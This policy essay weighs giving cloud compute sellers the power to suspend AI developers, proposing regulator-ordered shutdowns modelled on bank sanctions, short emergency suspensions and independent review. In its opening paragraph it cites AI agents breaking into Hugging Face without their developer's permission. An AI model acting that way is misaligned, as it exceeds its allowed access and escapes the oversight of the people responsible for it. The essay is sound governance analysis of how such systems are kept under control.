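The case for using sellers of computing power to stop a customer is strongest when the developer won't or can't stop. A developer might defy an order, or lose control of AI agents running on rented machines. The second possibility is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without OpenAI's permission. Heim and colleagues included enforcement among the roles they proposed for cloud companies, because a few companies own most of the large clusters and can switch them off. This makes them a useful last resort outside the lab.

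But switching off a large tenant is expensive if the suspicion is wrong. In the third quarter, Anthropic brought in an average of $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing. If the chips it rents from SpaceX for $3.1 billion a month bring in the same return, a week without them would cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion in revenue. A week's shutdown would be worth that loss to prevent $100 billion of damage if the chance of the damage was more than about 1.2%. It would never be worth it to stop a $10 million fraud, which Anthropic can deal with by closing an account.

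One seller also can't stop a lab that buys from several. Anthropic has copies of Claude on the machines of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. An order to stop a dangerous model would have to reach all of them at about the same time, and only the government or Anthropic itself could make sure that it did.

The main argument against giving sellers this power is that some of them compete with their tenants. SpaceX would have to judge whether Claude was dangerous while trying to sell Grok. Even if it judged honestly, Anthropic and its customers would have reason to doubt its decision. Tenants who feared a rival's judgment would also hide more of their work and report fewer problems, which would make dangers harder to find.

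Banks offer a better model. The government decides who goes on a sanctions list, and the bank only freezes the account. Compute sellers could work the same way. A court or regulator would decide that a tenant has to stop, and the seller would carry out the order.

The regulator would normally tell the tenant what it had found and give it a chance to answer or fix the problem. The regulator would start with the narrowest step that works, such as asking the developer to block an account or stop one training run. A tenant that lost could appeal the order in court and claim compensation if the order had no reasonable basis. The Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies to give customers reasons when they suspend them over illegal content or a breach of terms.

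Because some emergencies leave no time for a hearing, a seller could have the right to suspend a tenant immediately if it saw an attack in progress. It would have to tell the regulator at once and restore the service within, say, 72 hours unless the regulator agreed to a longer suspension. To remove the temptation to misuse this right, the law could also bar the seller from using the idle chips for its own models or renting them to anyone else until the review ended. If SpaceX suspended Anthropic without good reason, it would then lose over $100 million a day in rent, assuming Anthropic didn't have to pay for the time it was cut off.

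The reviewer would also have to be independent of the government department using the model. If the Pentagon could order Amazon to suspend Anthropic because Claude refused a military task, it could use the review process to punish a developer for its safety rules. A judge or specialist tribunal would be a better reviewer than an official whose department is a customer.

Enforcement through sellers would still miss developers that own their machines. Google, Meta and SpaceX can train models in their own data centres, where no seller can cut off their computing power. If regulators relied on sellers alone, Anthropic and OpenAI would face a control that did not apply to their richest competitors. An order to stop therefore has to bind the developer first, whoever owns the chips.
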